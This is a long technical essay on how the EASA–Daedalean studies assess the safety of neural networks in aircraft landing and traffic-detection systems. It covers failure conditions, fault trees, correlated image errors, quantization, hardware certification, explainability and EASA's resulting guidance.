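No comparable measurements appear to have been published for traffic detection. Cima and colleagues used the traffic system to illustrate a general discussion of assurance. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the runway detector as very similar to the traffic network, but did not publish measured detection rates for it either. Useful figures would include the share of aircraft the traffic system detects at each distance and its number of false alarms per flight hour.

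## From errors on single images to the probability of a dangerous failure

Daedalean measured errors per image, but authorities limit dangerous failures per flight hour. Developers connect the two in a safety assessment. They start with the aircraft and identify which failures are dangerous and what could cause them, then use the network's measured errors to estimate how often those causes occur. Balduzzi and colleagues did part of this work for the landing system, and Cima and colleagues did part for the traffic system. Neither group published a failure probability per flight hour.

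### Functions and failure conditions

The landing system detects a runway, gives guidance and monitors itself. Balduzzi and colleagues break each of these functions into smaller steps that they can assign to parts of the design. Monitoring, for example, includes checking the sensors and the image, testing components at power-up, deciding whether the output is good enough to show, and signalling when to abort a landing.

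The assessment covers what happens if each function stops or gives a wrong result, and whether the crew would be warned. It identifies ten failure conditions for the advisory use, eight minor and two major. The major ones are wrong guidance without a warning and loss of the monitoring function.

Cima and colleagues list five functions for the traffic system: detecting aircraft, tracking them, monitoring the system, exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft, and predicting and avoiding collisions. They also consider whether a threat, meaning another aircraft on a collision course, is present. The table compares the main conditions for the two systems.

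| Failure | Landing, advising a pilot | Landing, autonomous | Traffic, advising a pilot | Traffic, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor; hazardous with a threat |
| Output stops, no warning | Minor | Hazardous | Major; hazardous with a threat | Hazardous; catastrophic with a threat |
| Output is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor | Minor | Hazardous |
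| Output is wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic | Major; hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

An unannounced loss is more serious for the traffic system than for the landing system because the crew may not notice it. A pilot sees at once that landing guidance has disappeared, but a traffic display with no aircraft on it looks the same whether the sky is empty or the system has failed. The classification does not count any help from air traffic control, which may not be available, and it assumes that the crew look out for traffic as carefully as they would without the system.

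In the autonomous landing system, an unannounced loss of guidance is hazardous rather than catastrophic because the autopilot would hold the aircraft's attitude and altitude instead of continuing the approach. But unannounced wrong guidance could make the autopilot fly the aircraft into the ground.

False detections can also be catastrophic for an autonomous traffic system, since it could descend close to the ground to avoid an aircraft that does not exist. So developers cannot make such a system safe simply by lowering its detection threshold until it misses almost nothing.

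### Assurance levels and fault trees

The guidance and monitoring functions rise from DAL C to DAL A when the landing system guides an autonomous aircraft, but runway detection stays at DAL D. EASA and Daedalean left the traffic system's levels and fault tree out of the public edition of the second report for confidentiality. If failure severity maps to DAL in the usual way, the traffic system's detection and tracking functions would need DAL B even when they only advise a pilot.

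A fault tree works backwards from a failure condition to its possible causes. Engineers add the probabilities of rare causes when any one of them can produce the failure, and multiply the probabilities when several independent causes must occur together. Balduzzi and colleagues drew fault trees for two failure conditions they had seen in the Florida flights.

The first condition is that guidance stops and the function that should warn of the loss also fails. Guidance can stop because the light sensor fails, the software fails to prepare the image, or the detection network misses the runway in several consecutive images.

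The other tree is for wrong guidance without a warning. It lists these causes:

- The crew select the wrong runway, or the system locks on to the wrong one.
- The system locks on to something that is not a runway.
- The database contains the wrong runway dimensions.
- The detector does not establish a track, and the software extrapolates the position.

Daedalean had not yet implemented the monitors when it made the flights, so the warning failed every time. The fault trees therefore show no protection against the faults that occurred.

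Neither tree contains probabilities. The tree for wrong guidance also does not list a large error by the runway extractor as a separate cause, although Daedalean measured this network's errors more thoroughly than any other network's. Such an error would presumably fall under the tree's general heading of incorrect quantities derived from a track.

The tree also gives a reason to doubt that DAL D is high enough for runway detection. If the detector locks on to a road or the wrong runway, the guidance will be wrong, so detection contributes to a major condition in the advisory use and a catastrophic one in the autonomous use. In the advisory use, the pilot can check a small picture of the detected runway, which partly justifies the lower level, but nobody does this in an autonomous aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues included the autonomous use only as an example outside the scope of their project,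 but a full assessment would have to justify DAL D or raise the level.

### From images to flight hours

The landing system processes six images a second, or 21,600 an hour. If every wrong image counted as a failure, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 216 failures an hour. However, the system gives guidance only during the approach, which lasts 68 seconds at 90 knots, and the camera takes about 408 images in that time.

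Suppose an aircraft makes one approach per flight hour and wrong guidance may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, the usual limit for a major condition on a large aeroplane. If an error on one image were enough to cause wrong guidance, and errors were independent, the network could be wrong on at most about one image in 41 million.

One bad image rarely matters because the software after the network combines many images. A dangerous failure requires a run of errors long enough to get through that software. Suppose the network misses 1 per cent of images and a failure requires ten misses in a row. The probability that it misses ten given images is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the misses are independent, but 1 per cent if they are fully correlated, so that the network misses either all ten or none.

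Cases in between can be modeled by assuming that the chance of missing an image depends only on whether the network missed the one before. If r is the probability of another miss after a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁹.

| Relation between misses | r | Probability of missing ten given images |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Moderately correlated | 0.50 | 0.002% |
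| Correlated over about three seconds | 0.90 | 0.4% |
| Fully correlated | 1 | 1% |

The average error per image is the same in every row, so a team that knew it exactly still could not tell whether its system was far better than the catastrophic limit requires or a thousand times worse than the major limit allows. The team also has to measure how likely an error on one image is to be followed by an error on the next.

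### How long the errors last

Cima and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can be wrong on an image. The error may be an isolated fault in the network's response, in which case changing a single pixel could correct it, and the network will probably be right on the next image. Or the aircraft may be in conditions where the task is harder or the network had little training data, in which case it will probably be wrong on the next image too.

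Balduzzi and colleagues measured which pattern dominates in the runway extractor. They calculated the autocorrelation ρ(k), which measures how strongly an error predicts the error k images later, and added the values up:

τ = 1 + 2 × (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …)

The result, called the integrated autocorrelation time, is roughly how far apart in time two images must be for their errors to count as unrelated. The table gives it in seconds, first for all the real approaches in the training set together and then for two individual approaches as examples.

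| Output | Training approaches | Valkaria example | Buochs example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.09 | 0.56 | 2.43 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.52 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Inclination angle | 3.36 | 1.56 | 6.00 |
| Left-right angle | 3.00 | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| Bisector angle | 2.72 | 1.57 | 2.54 |
| Threshold distance | Not given | 1.28 | 2.00 |

Errors typically persist well beyond the next image. How long they last varies by a factor of ten between outputs and approaches, so designing a filter around a single average is risky.

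For estimating an average error, n correlated images give about as much information as n/τ independent ones, where τ is measured in images and is about 18 here. The 408 images of one approach therefore count as about 23 independent images, and a test set of 10,000 images counts as about 560. With a δ of 0.001, this correction raises the Hoeffding bound for the 10,000 images from 0.020 to 0.083.

Even this correction is optimistic, because the method ignores errors that stay constant throughout an approach. It also uses the training approaches, on which the network should do best, and errors may well last longer on an unfamiliar runway.

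### What the filters remove

Balduzzi and colleagues first calculated how much a small error in each of the extractor's six numbers changes the computed position of an aircraft between 500 metres and 3 kilometres from a runway 30 metres wide. When the aircraft is within 1 kilometre and aligned with the runway, such errors hardly change the computed distance, altitude and glide slope. Farther out and higher up, a small error in the left-right angle can cause a large error in altitude. The system is therefore least sensitive to these errors close to the ground, where a wrong altitude is most dangerous, although the pilot also has the least time to correct it there.

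They then simulated how filtering affects the errors. They generated two artificial approaches, one straight and one with sideways deviations of about 200 metres, and calculated the correct values of the six numbers at each moment. They added random errors to these values, drawn from the distributions in their performance guarantees. They ran each approach 20 times and compared three ways of processing the results.

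| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No filter | Little average error, but noisy positions, especially on the curved approach |
| Hull moving average over two seconds | Less noise and no visible delay, but some outliers on the curved approach |
| Kalman filter | Much less noise and no large outliers on either approach |

A Hull moving average combines averages over longer and shorter periods to reduce the delay that ordinary averaging causes. The landing system's Kalman filter uses only camera images, not data from motion sensors or the pilot's control inputs.

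Balduzzi and colleagues call the simulation a faithful way to analyse performance without more flights, but it contained only errors that a filter handles well. They drew each error independently of the one before, although they had measured correlations lasting about three seconds, and they left out the runway with clearly biased errors.

Taking a plain average over two seconds, or 12 images, reduces the standard deviation of the error by 71 per cent if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors decays steadily with an integrated time of three seconds, the reduction is only 18 per cent, because the error is much the same in most of the 12 images. Averaging does not reduce a constant error.

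A Kalman filter combines the images in a more sophisticated way than averaging, but the standard version also assumes independent errors. If the errors are correlated, the filter underestimates the uncertainty in its position estimate because it counts images that share an error as independent evidence. In the averaging example, the assumed standard deviation would be about a third of the true one. The landing system withholds guidance when the filter's estimated uncertainty is too high, so an estimate that is too low would let through some of the guidance that this check should stop.

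Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and, for a complete analysis, propose finding out what causes the correlation, including it in the simulation, or using a filter designed for correlated errors. They would also simulate a very large number of approaches. Even if the simulation is realistic, twenty runs without an outlier show only that outliers occur on fewer than 14 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence.

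### How the tracker changes the error rate

In the landing system, the tracker starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues published the calculations for runways, and describe them as similar to the traffic calculations in the confidential part of the second report.

The EASA–Daedalean studies first consider false tracks. Suppose the network produces a false detection with probability p per image, at a random place. To form a track, n such detections must fall within a small region covering a fraction A of the image. The probability of this is at most (A × p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, A = 0.01 and n = 5, this upper bound is 10⁻¹⁵.

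This calculation does not cover mistakes that recur in every image, such as taking a stretch of road for a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues treat these separately, as systematic errors that the W-shaped process should eliminate. All the false detections in the Florida flights were systematic errors, which the team attributes to a lack of data and to a detection threshold it had chosen to avoid misses.

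For a network that misses 10 per cent of images, they then calculate the probability that the tracker would lose a runway during five minutes of tracking, again assuming that images are independent. The probability is 1.6 per cent if the tracker drops the track after five misses in a row, and about one in 6 million if it waits for ten. If the detector's misses were as persistent as the extractor's errors, the tracker would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes, even with a limit of ten. Daedalean published no correlation times for the detector, so the true figure for a limit of ten could lie anywhere between these two results.

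Waiting longer before dropping a track also has a drawback. During ten missed images, an aircraft at 90 knots flies about 77 metres while the software extrapolates its position. Extrapolation is one of the causes in the fault tree for wrong guidance, so waiting longer replaces some losses of guidance, which are minor, with a risk of unannounced wrong guidance, which is major.

Starting a track also takes time. With a miss rate of 5 per cent and five detections required, the average delay is just under a second. This delay could matter more for the traffic system, because two aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots each get about 120 metres closer every second.

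The assumption that errors on successive images are independent is especially doubtful for traffic on a collision course. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the other aircraft stays in the same direction as seen from the cockpit, so it remains in almost the same place in the camera image and slowly grows. If the network misses it against a patch of forest, it will probably miss it again in the next image, which looks nearly identical. An aircraft that is passing safely moves across the image and gives the network more varied views.

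Missing an aircraft is dangerous only if that aircraft is a threat, so dangerous misses are rarer per flight hour than misses overall. If an aircraft meets a threat once in 1,000 flight hours, and the limit is one dangerous miss in 10 million flight hours, the system can miss at most one threat in 10,000. Developers would have to measure this rate per encounter, because an average over images cannot establish it.

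### Whether a network has a failure probability

In conventional safety assessments, engineers treat programming errors as systematic and control them through the assurance level, without giving them a failure probability. The EASA–Daedalean approach keeps the assurance level for the network but adapts the method considerably by also treating the network's errors as frequencies that developers can measure and put into a fault tree. EASA (2020) summarized the first report as finding traditional safety assessment methods compatible with neural networks, "with some adaptations".

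The best argument against putting a network's failure rate in a fault tree is that a trained network is deterministic. Given the same image, it makes the same mistake every time, in every aircraft that carries it. Its failure rate therefore depends on which images the aircraft encounters as well as on the network, and the rate changes when an operator moves to another airport or flies more often at dusk. Multiplying probabilities, which works for two separate pumps, gives the wrong answer for two copies of the same network. On this view, the network's failure rate in the fault tree has a much weaker basis than a pump's.

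The best argument in favour is that developers know their network will make mistakes. A conventional team can aim to find and remove every programming error, and can reasonably decline to predict how many remain. But a team whose detector misses 1 per cent of test images has to include those misses in the safety assessment, recording how often they occur and showing that the rest of the system can tolerate them, as engineers do for a radar that sometimes misses its target.

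Cima and colleagues make this comparison by describing the network as a noisy sensor. The comparison's main weakness, they note, is that engineers can measure a sensor's noise by repeating a measurement, but running a network twice on the same image gives the same answer. Instead, they suggest comparing successive images or several networks, or adding noise to the input. Successive images only work as repeated measurements to the extent that the network's errors on them are unrelated.

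The studies also note that filters usually require an average error of zero, while a generalization bound only shows that the average size of the errors is small. If a test reveals a systematic error, the team should correct the training data. If that fails, the team should identify the conditions in which the error occurs and handle them separately. The team should also check the average error within parts of the operational domain.

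In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets out an example of how to get from measured performance to safety requirements:

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the network and the conventional software around it.
2. List the ways in which the learned component can fail.
3. Choose error measures that reflect those failures, and set early targets.
4. Translate measured performance into a probability for each failure.
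5. Calculate a generalization bound, and use it to set a safety margin.
6. Recalculate the probabilities with that margin.
7. Work out how the filters and trackers change them.
8. Examine the cases with large errors, and limit or redesign the system where necessary.
9. Derive the safety requirements.

Correlation matters most in the seventh step. EASA expects filtering and tracking to improve performance. They usually do, but the size of the improvement depends on how long errors persist. The agency warns that the errors are averages and that the assessment must account for this. It says in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

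In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) addresses the third step. He proposes measuring an exceedance rate, which is how often an error is above a set threshold, and applies it to a system that helps helicopters align with a runway. This rate is closer to a failure probability than an average error is, because an average can obscure a few large errors among many small ones. But it is still a rate per output, and he leaves converting it to a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

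A measured frequency is reasonable for isolated errors in conditions that the test data cover well. Errors caused by a particular runway, object or kind of light behave much more like programming errors. They occur as often as aircraft meet that condition, and a developer who has not identified the condition cannot estimate how often that is. The false detections in Florida were of this kind. It would therefore be safer to count failures per approach or per encounter, over a random sample of runways or traffic situations, and to use image error rates mainly for designing the filters.

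### Credit for monitors, other sensors and the pilot

The network might need less assurance if another part of the aircraft can catch its mistakes. If guidance is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and an independent monitor misses one wrong output in 1,000, undetected wrong guidance occurs on one approach in a million. With one approach per flight hour, this would just meet the limit for a catastrophic condition on a small Class I aeroplane.

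This result holds only if the monitor's failures are independent of the network's. If one wrong output in ten has a cause that also makes the monitor miss the error, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use, undetected wrong guidance occurs on at least one approach in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. A monitor based on satellite navigation would avoid the shared camera, but the landing system could then no longer serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails.

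Cima and colleagues require a high level for the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution detector together, and they do not let an outside monitor lower it. They cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of such safety arrangements. They leave open whether later work could justify giving a monitor some credit.

Balduzzi and colleagues are less strict about the autonomous landing system. They write that an independent monitor or cross-check is needed to reduce the criticality of undetected wrong guidance, but they still assign DAL A to the guidance function and do not calculate how much a monitor would help. EASA currently allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside a learned component, and accepts no learned components at DAL A or B. Learned components in the same system may have different levels if the safety analysis supports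 this.

The pilot receives credit through the lower level assigned to advisory guidance. This is normal practice, but as with a monitor, it raises the question of whether the pilot's failures are independent of the network's. Glare and haze make a runway harder for both the pilot and the camera to see, and both have trouble spotting a small aircraft against dark ground. Neither safety assessment estimates how often a pilot would fail to notice a wrong output in the conditions where the network is most likely to produce one.

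## Moving the network to the aircraft computer, and explaining its outputs

Any failure probability calculated this way is based on errors the developers measured on their own computers. The aircraft will run a converted copy of the network on different hardware, and Cima and colleagues devote a chapter of the second report to what this move can change. Small changes matter in a landing system. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, an error of more than two pixels in a runway's corners can, at a typical distance, shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

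### What can change during conversion

On a development computer, a framework such as TensorFlow represents the network as a graph of operations and passes each operation to libraries written for the graphics processor. To move the network, developers export the graph to a neutral format, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the aircraft's processor. Cima and colleagues write that practitioners will "unanimously confirm" that networks behave differently after such moves. They give several reasons:

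- Two systems may handle the edge of an image differently in an operation of the same name, or use different default settings for it.
- Some operations work differently in training. Dropout, for example, switches off neurons at random while the network learns, and the conversion has to disable it.
- The order of additions affects rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, because each step rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among many cores, so it may add in a different order from the aircraft's processor.

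Developers can convert the network back and compare the resulting graph with the original. This catches conversion errors, but two processors can still execute the same graph differently.

Some optimizations, such as merging successive operations to save memory or calculating constants in advance, in principle preserve the function the network computes, and developers may be able to prove that they do. Quantization and pruning change that function.

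### Quantization and pruning

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces these with small integers, often the 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. The 2.25 million weights of one runway-extractor model would then take up 2.25 megabytes instead of 9, and many processors calculate faster with integers. The usual method converts a number x into an integer q, and back into an approximate value x′, as follows:

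q = round(x / s) − z

x′ = s × (q + z)

The step size s is the range of the original numbers divided by 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of bits, and z shifts the result into the available integers. For example, if the weights in one layer lie between −1 and 1.55 and n is 8, then s is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01 and z is 28.

| Original weight | Rounded x / s | Stored integer | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
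| 0.234 | 23 | −5 | 0.23 |
| 0.554 | 55 | 27 | 0.55 |
| −0.786 | −79 | −107 | −0.79 |

No weight changes by more than 0.005. But if a neuron multiplies each of these weights by an input of 1 and adds the results, the sum is 0.002 before quantization and −0.01 afterwards. If the software reports an object whenever the sum is positive, it will now miss the object. In a real network, many of the rounding errors cancel out, but a result close to a threshold can still cross it.

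The step size also depends on the range of the weights. If one unusually large weight raised the maximum from 1.55 to 24.5, the step size for the whole layer would increase tenfold to 0.1, and 0.234 would become 0.2.

Developers know the weights in advance, but the intermediate results depend on the image. Dynamic quantization calculates the range of these results for every image, which takes time. Static quantization fixes the range beforehand, using a representative sample of images. If the sample gives a range of −1 to 1.55 and an image in flight produces a value of 3, the software stores 127, which represents 1.55. An image with stronger glare than any in the sample could therefore lose information that the original network would have used, and the converted network could perform badly on an image that the original handles well.

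Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Some accuracy is still lost, but this happens before developers verify the network.

Pruning removes weights or whole filters that contribute little, usually followed by more training. In one experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, Li and colleagues cut about 30 per cent of the arithmetic from two image classifiers. The error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent for one and from 6.96 to 6.94 per cent for the other. These averages do not show whether the pruned networks fail on the same images as the originals. The first classifier got 675 of the 10,000 test images wrong before pruning and 660 afterwards, but it may have got some of those 660 right before. A team that had studied the original network's failures for its safety assessment would have to study the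 pruned network's failures too.

### Two ways to keep the guarantee

Developers can carry the measured performance over to the aircraft by showing that the converted network's outputs stay close to the original's. The strongest condition is that both networks give the same output for every possible image. A weaker one is that their outputs never differ by more than a small amount ε, and the weakest is that they differ by at most ε on average. If the original network's average error is at most 2 pixels and the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.5 pixels on average, the converted network's average error is at most 2.5 pixels.

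After quantization or pruning, engineers can rarely prove a useful bound on the change in the network's output that holds for every image. The average change is easier to estimate and needs no labels, but because the estimate comes from a finite sample, it needs its own generalization bound.

This route also requires confidence in the computers that produced the original result. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files, and it ran on drivers whose code the manufacturers keep secret. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without verifying it. Cima and colleagues think a training environment might be unable to meet the requirements for a tool that produces part of the airborne software.

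The other route is to run the test images on the aircraft's computer and calculate the generalization bound from those results. This is valid because most such bounds depend on the final network, the family it belongs to and the data, not on how the network was trained. A fault in the training software may produce a worse network, but the test results will then be worse too.

At six images a second, the test takes as long as the recording did, or 46 hours of machine time for a million images. That is manageable once, but the team has to repeat the test after every change to the network or the processor. If the team revises the quantization after a poor result, the revised network also counts as another model tested on the same images, which loosens the bound. The result also depends on the processor continuing to execute the network correctly in service. A run in a warm laboratory does not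 show that it will do so at −15 °C, the lowest operating temperature for the traffic system.

Cima and colleagues recommend that developers quantize and prune during training where possible, check generalization on the development computer, and assess the effect of the conversion mainly for traceability. Developers should then verify on the aircraft's computer any properties they could not carry over with enough confidence. Retesting is a sounder basis for the guarantee than assessing the conversion. Comparing the original and converted networks image by image is still worthwhile, because it could reveal a single runway on which the conversion made performance worse even though the averages hardly changed.

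The FAA project barely tested this step. For lack of time, Balduzzi and colleagues flew the networks on commercial development hardware with a graphics processor. They converted the TensorFlow models with Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, and needed neither quantization nor pruning to reach the required speed. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Pushing the Envelope* (2022) reported Daedalean's claim to have proven that its networks can be shown to be reliable on avionics hardware. The Florida flights cannot support that claim because no such hardware was on board.

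### The appendix on graphics processors

Choosing a processor is difficult because vision networks need so much arithmetic. Daedalean's products required 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera. Manufacturers sell ordinary processors with certification evidence, but these are too slow. Graphics processors are fast enough, and the appendix that Cima and colleagues withheld until January 2024 examines whether such chips could meet two sets of EASA guidance. AMC 20-152A covers airborne electronic hardware, including commercial chips, and AMC 20-193 covers multicore processors, on which programs running at the same time can delay each other. Daedalean worked from a proposed version of AMC 20-193 because EASA had not yet issued the final one.

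| Guidance | What it asks for | Problem, according to Daedalean |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 20-152A | Manuals, lists of known faults and a mature design | Manufacturers treat the details as trade secrets, fix faults silently in the drivers and replace designs within a few years |
| AMC 20-152A | Evidence of reliability when a chip operates outside its specification | Clocks may fail in extreme cold, and two chips sold as the same product can differ in timing because the maker has disabled different faulty regions |
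| AMC 20-152A | Assurance of the chip's built-in microcode | One AMD design comes with about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode, which controls power and scheduling |
| AMC 20-152A | A verified interface between hardware and software | No maker of a fast enough chip would supply the information, even after Daedalean signed legal agreements |
| AMC 20-193 | Software assigned to cores at start-up | The hardware assigns many small tasks to cores as it runs |
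| AMC 20-193 | Documented settings and control of shared resources | Documentation may not exist, and the graphics processor can compete with the main processor for memory |

Daedalean did find some points in favour of graphics processors. A neural network runs only a few different small programs, and neighbouring cores execute the same one almost in step, so engineers could measure the timing and model it well. The company concluded that meeting AMC 20-193 was "not infeasible" but hard.

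Most of these obstacles come from secrecy, so a manufacturer could remove many of them by opening its documentation. Daedalean saw no economic reason for one to do so, because aviation buys so few chips. The appendix dates from 2021 and lists one company's reasons for a choice it had already made. It includes suspicions, for example that manufacturers leave functions undocumented to avoid patent lawsuits, but no timing measurements.

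Daedalean preferred field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure themselves. FPGAs give developers far more insight and control, but require them to design and verify the circuits, and probably an instruction set and a compiler. Such hardware often favours integer arithmetic, which makes quantization more likely. So although FPGAs are easier to document, they may require a larger change to the network.

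### What counts as an explanation

Retesting the network on the aircraft's computer can show that it still performs well, but not what it has learned to look for. EASA's 2021 guidance defined explainability as the capability to give people "understandable and relevant information" about how a system reaches its results. Cima and colleagues found so many conflicting definitions in the literature that they chose not to add another. They used the dictionary sense of making something understandable or giving the reason for it, and treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms.

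The studies classify explanations by what they explain (the whole system or one output), who receives them, and how much time and expertise that person has. For example, a pilot on approach has seconds to use an explanation, while an accident investigator can spend weeks on one image.

Under this broad definition, they count learning assurance as an explanation of the whole system, and call it stronger than any available for complex human decisions. This stretches the word "explanation" too far. A bound gives a reason to expect correct outputs, but its proof doesn't show whether the network finds a runway by its edges or by the trees beside it.

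The EASA–Daedalean studies identify two main uses for further explanations. During development, engineers can use them to discover that a network relies on something it should not, which usually means the team described the operational domain incorrectly. In flight, explanations can help a pilot decide how far to trust an output.

Under the proposals for pilots, the traffic system can show an enlarged picture of each aircraft it has detected, and mark which positions it measured and which it extrapolated. The picture lets the pilot check each detection, which is more useful in a cockpit than an explanation of the network's calculations. It does not help when the network misses an aircraft, which is more dangerous than a false detection. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a detection is harder to justify than its presence.

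### The traffic cone and the helicopter

The traffic cone that Daedalean's network mistook for a helicopter shows how explanations of a network's outputs can help during development. If the triangular part under the R66's rotor caused the error, the network had learned from its training data that such a triangle is good evidence of a helicopter, which isn't true on the ground at an airfield.

Engineers would first want to know whether the mistake is systematic. They could look for training images that produce similar activity inside the network. If those images show R66s, they could blur the part under the rotor and see whether the network's confidence score for a helicopter falls. They could also compute a saliency map to see which parts of the image affected the output. The remedy would then be to add more training images of cones labelled as background and more of other types of helicopter.

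Cima and colleagues print the false detection beside a photograph of an R66, but they show no saliency map or blurring test to confirm the link. They write only that such methods could have helped to understand the error. The resemblance is a plausible explanation, but people can easily find plausible explanations for mistakes.

Saliency maps can encourage such stories. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods produce much the same map whether or not the network has been trained, because they mostly trace the edges in the image. Guided backpropagation failed their tests, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to set requirements before choosing a method. The maps should change when the trained network is replaced with an untrained one or one trained on shuffled labels. They should be computed without the correct answer,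 and on known images they should be strongest around the object.

### Which parts of the image the landing network uses

Balduzzi and colleagues used a method that depends directly on the network's output. They moved a blurred square of 8 by 8 pixels across the 128-by-128-pixel runway crop and recorded how far each placement shifted the computed aircraft position. They chose blurring because a black square would make the image less like the training data.

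They applied this to one landing approach each at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria. The network was most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and lines, and to the horizon. Using the horizon is reasonable because the edges of a runway on level ground appear to meet there, but it could cause errors where hills hide the true horizon. At Buochs, the network relied less on the corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer.

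In a second test, they blurred either the whole runway or everything except the runway, and tracked the errors throughout each approach. As they had expected, blurring the runway almost always raised the errors much more than blurring the surroundings. They marked four intervals to examine further.

| Approach | Seconds before the threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Brno | 34 to 26 | Glide slope |
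| Buochs | 90 to 75 | Glide slope |
| Buochs | 53 to 43 | Sideways deviation |
| Valkaria | 58 to 38 | Glide slope |

The Valkaria interval covers about a third of the plotted approach, so it is more than a brief irregularity.

The results are good evidence that the network does not find its position mainly from the scenery. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a network can use the right part of an image and still measure it badly. The maps for Brno looked much as they should, although an intermediate version of the network had made unusually large vertical errors there and underestimated them. All three runways were in the training data. The same test on the runways excluded from training, where the errors were far larger, might have shown what the network had memorized.

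### Can explanations replace statistics?

In the short video *Explainable AI* (2022), subtitled "Beware What You Wish For", Daedalean rejects some engineers' hope that explanations would restore the traceability that DO-178C requires. The company proposes instead to demonstrate generalization and measure the gaps between development and operating conditions.

Daedalean is right about traceability. A reviewer needs a requirement that predates the code and specifies what it must do. A heat map made afterwards shows which pixels mattered, but not how the network should have turned them into six numbers, and it gives no failure rate for a fault tree. Engineers would hardly need the network if they could write down the whole calculation in a form that people understand.

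The statistical evidence can also fail to reveal that a network relies on a feature some runways lack. For example, many runways have a row of lights beside them that shows pilots the correct glide slope. Suppose a network learns to use these lights, and every runway in the test set has them. The test error will be low and the bound tight, but the network may fail at a runway without the lights, and nobody will have listed them as an operating condition. Blurring the lights in a few test images would expose the problem before flight.

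Explanations are therefore most useful for refuting a claim about what a network has learned. Cima and colleagues similarly compare them to classical tests, which gather evidence against the hypothesis that the network uses its data wrongly. A map without suspicious spots is weaker evidence, because the engineer may not have looked at the image that would have revealed one.

### Evidence from inside the network

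The content and style patterns used by the monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* can also provide evidence before a network flies. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet explain every decision of a deep network, so it proposes a minimum condition that the network must keep content, such as runway edges, separate from style, such as haze, and base its answer mostly on content.

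They designed their network so that they could check this. A vision transformer, a type of network that keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, does nearly all the computation. A final step with only about 1,500 weights scores each patch for each runway corner and takes a weighted average of the patch positions. This step is too small to do much further calculation, so the researchers could compare how much weight it gives to each internal pattern, and they found that almost all of the weight fell on content.

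A saliency map covers one image at a time, whereas this result concerns the weights, which stay the same for every image. The result depends heavily on the researchers' definition of content as any pattern that behaves alike across their four image sources. A road beside a particular runway would look similar in all four, so a network that had memorized the road could pass. The method is also hard to apply to Daedalean's networks, which are convolutional. The researchers gave up that design because its internal numbers are much harder to separate into patterns, so a developer who wants this kind of evidence has to plan for it before training.

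In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system for steering an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. They treat its neural network as a black box and write requirements to contain the risks of its unpredictable behaviour.

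## What EASA adopted from the reports and what it left open

EASA did not promise to accept this evidence, even from a developer who has gathered all of it. Cima and colleagues state that the second report should not create "any expectations with respect to any future certification or approval whatsoever". They offer its contents for information only, under the terms of the research contract.

The press release for the first report was bolder. *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), Airscope's reprint of the release, says the project's calculations show that it is possible to guarantee the safety of neural networks "at the appropriate levels of criticality". It does not specify those levels, although the failure rates permitted for DAL D and DAL A on a large aeroplane differ by a factor of a million. David Haber, who led the project at Daedalean,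 was more cautious in the same release, saying that "more work is required to bring neural networks to full certification".

In its announcement, EASA called the report a "first major step" and said that it still had to generalize guidelines developed for a single system. A year later, EASA wrote that the project had shown that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible, and left out its earlier reservations. The second project does not explain the change, because it dealt with hardware, explanations and safety assessment and published no measured error rates.

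All these statements describe research. EASA set out its expectations for applicants in separate guidance, which adopts much of the two reports but restricts learned components to less critical functions.

### How the ideas entered EASA's guidance

EASA published its first roadmap for artificial intelligence in February 2020, a month before the first report. The agency planned to write guidance, turn it into rules, and later adapt both to fully autonomous flight. It released its first draft guidance in April 2021, while the second project was still running, and Cima and colleagues write that the project and the guidance work benefited from each other.

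EASA published the final version, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021. EASA wanted it to show applicants early what the agency might expect, and to serve as a baseline for systems with more authority. A second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, appeared in March 2024 and is more than a hundred pages longer. Its author, Guillaume Soudain, had led the first project for EASA and co-written the second report. Largely the same people therefore carried the ideas from research into guidance, although EASA also consulted the public on the 2021 draft.

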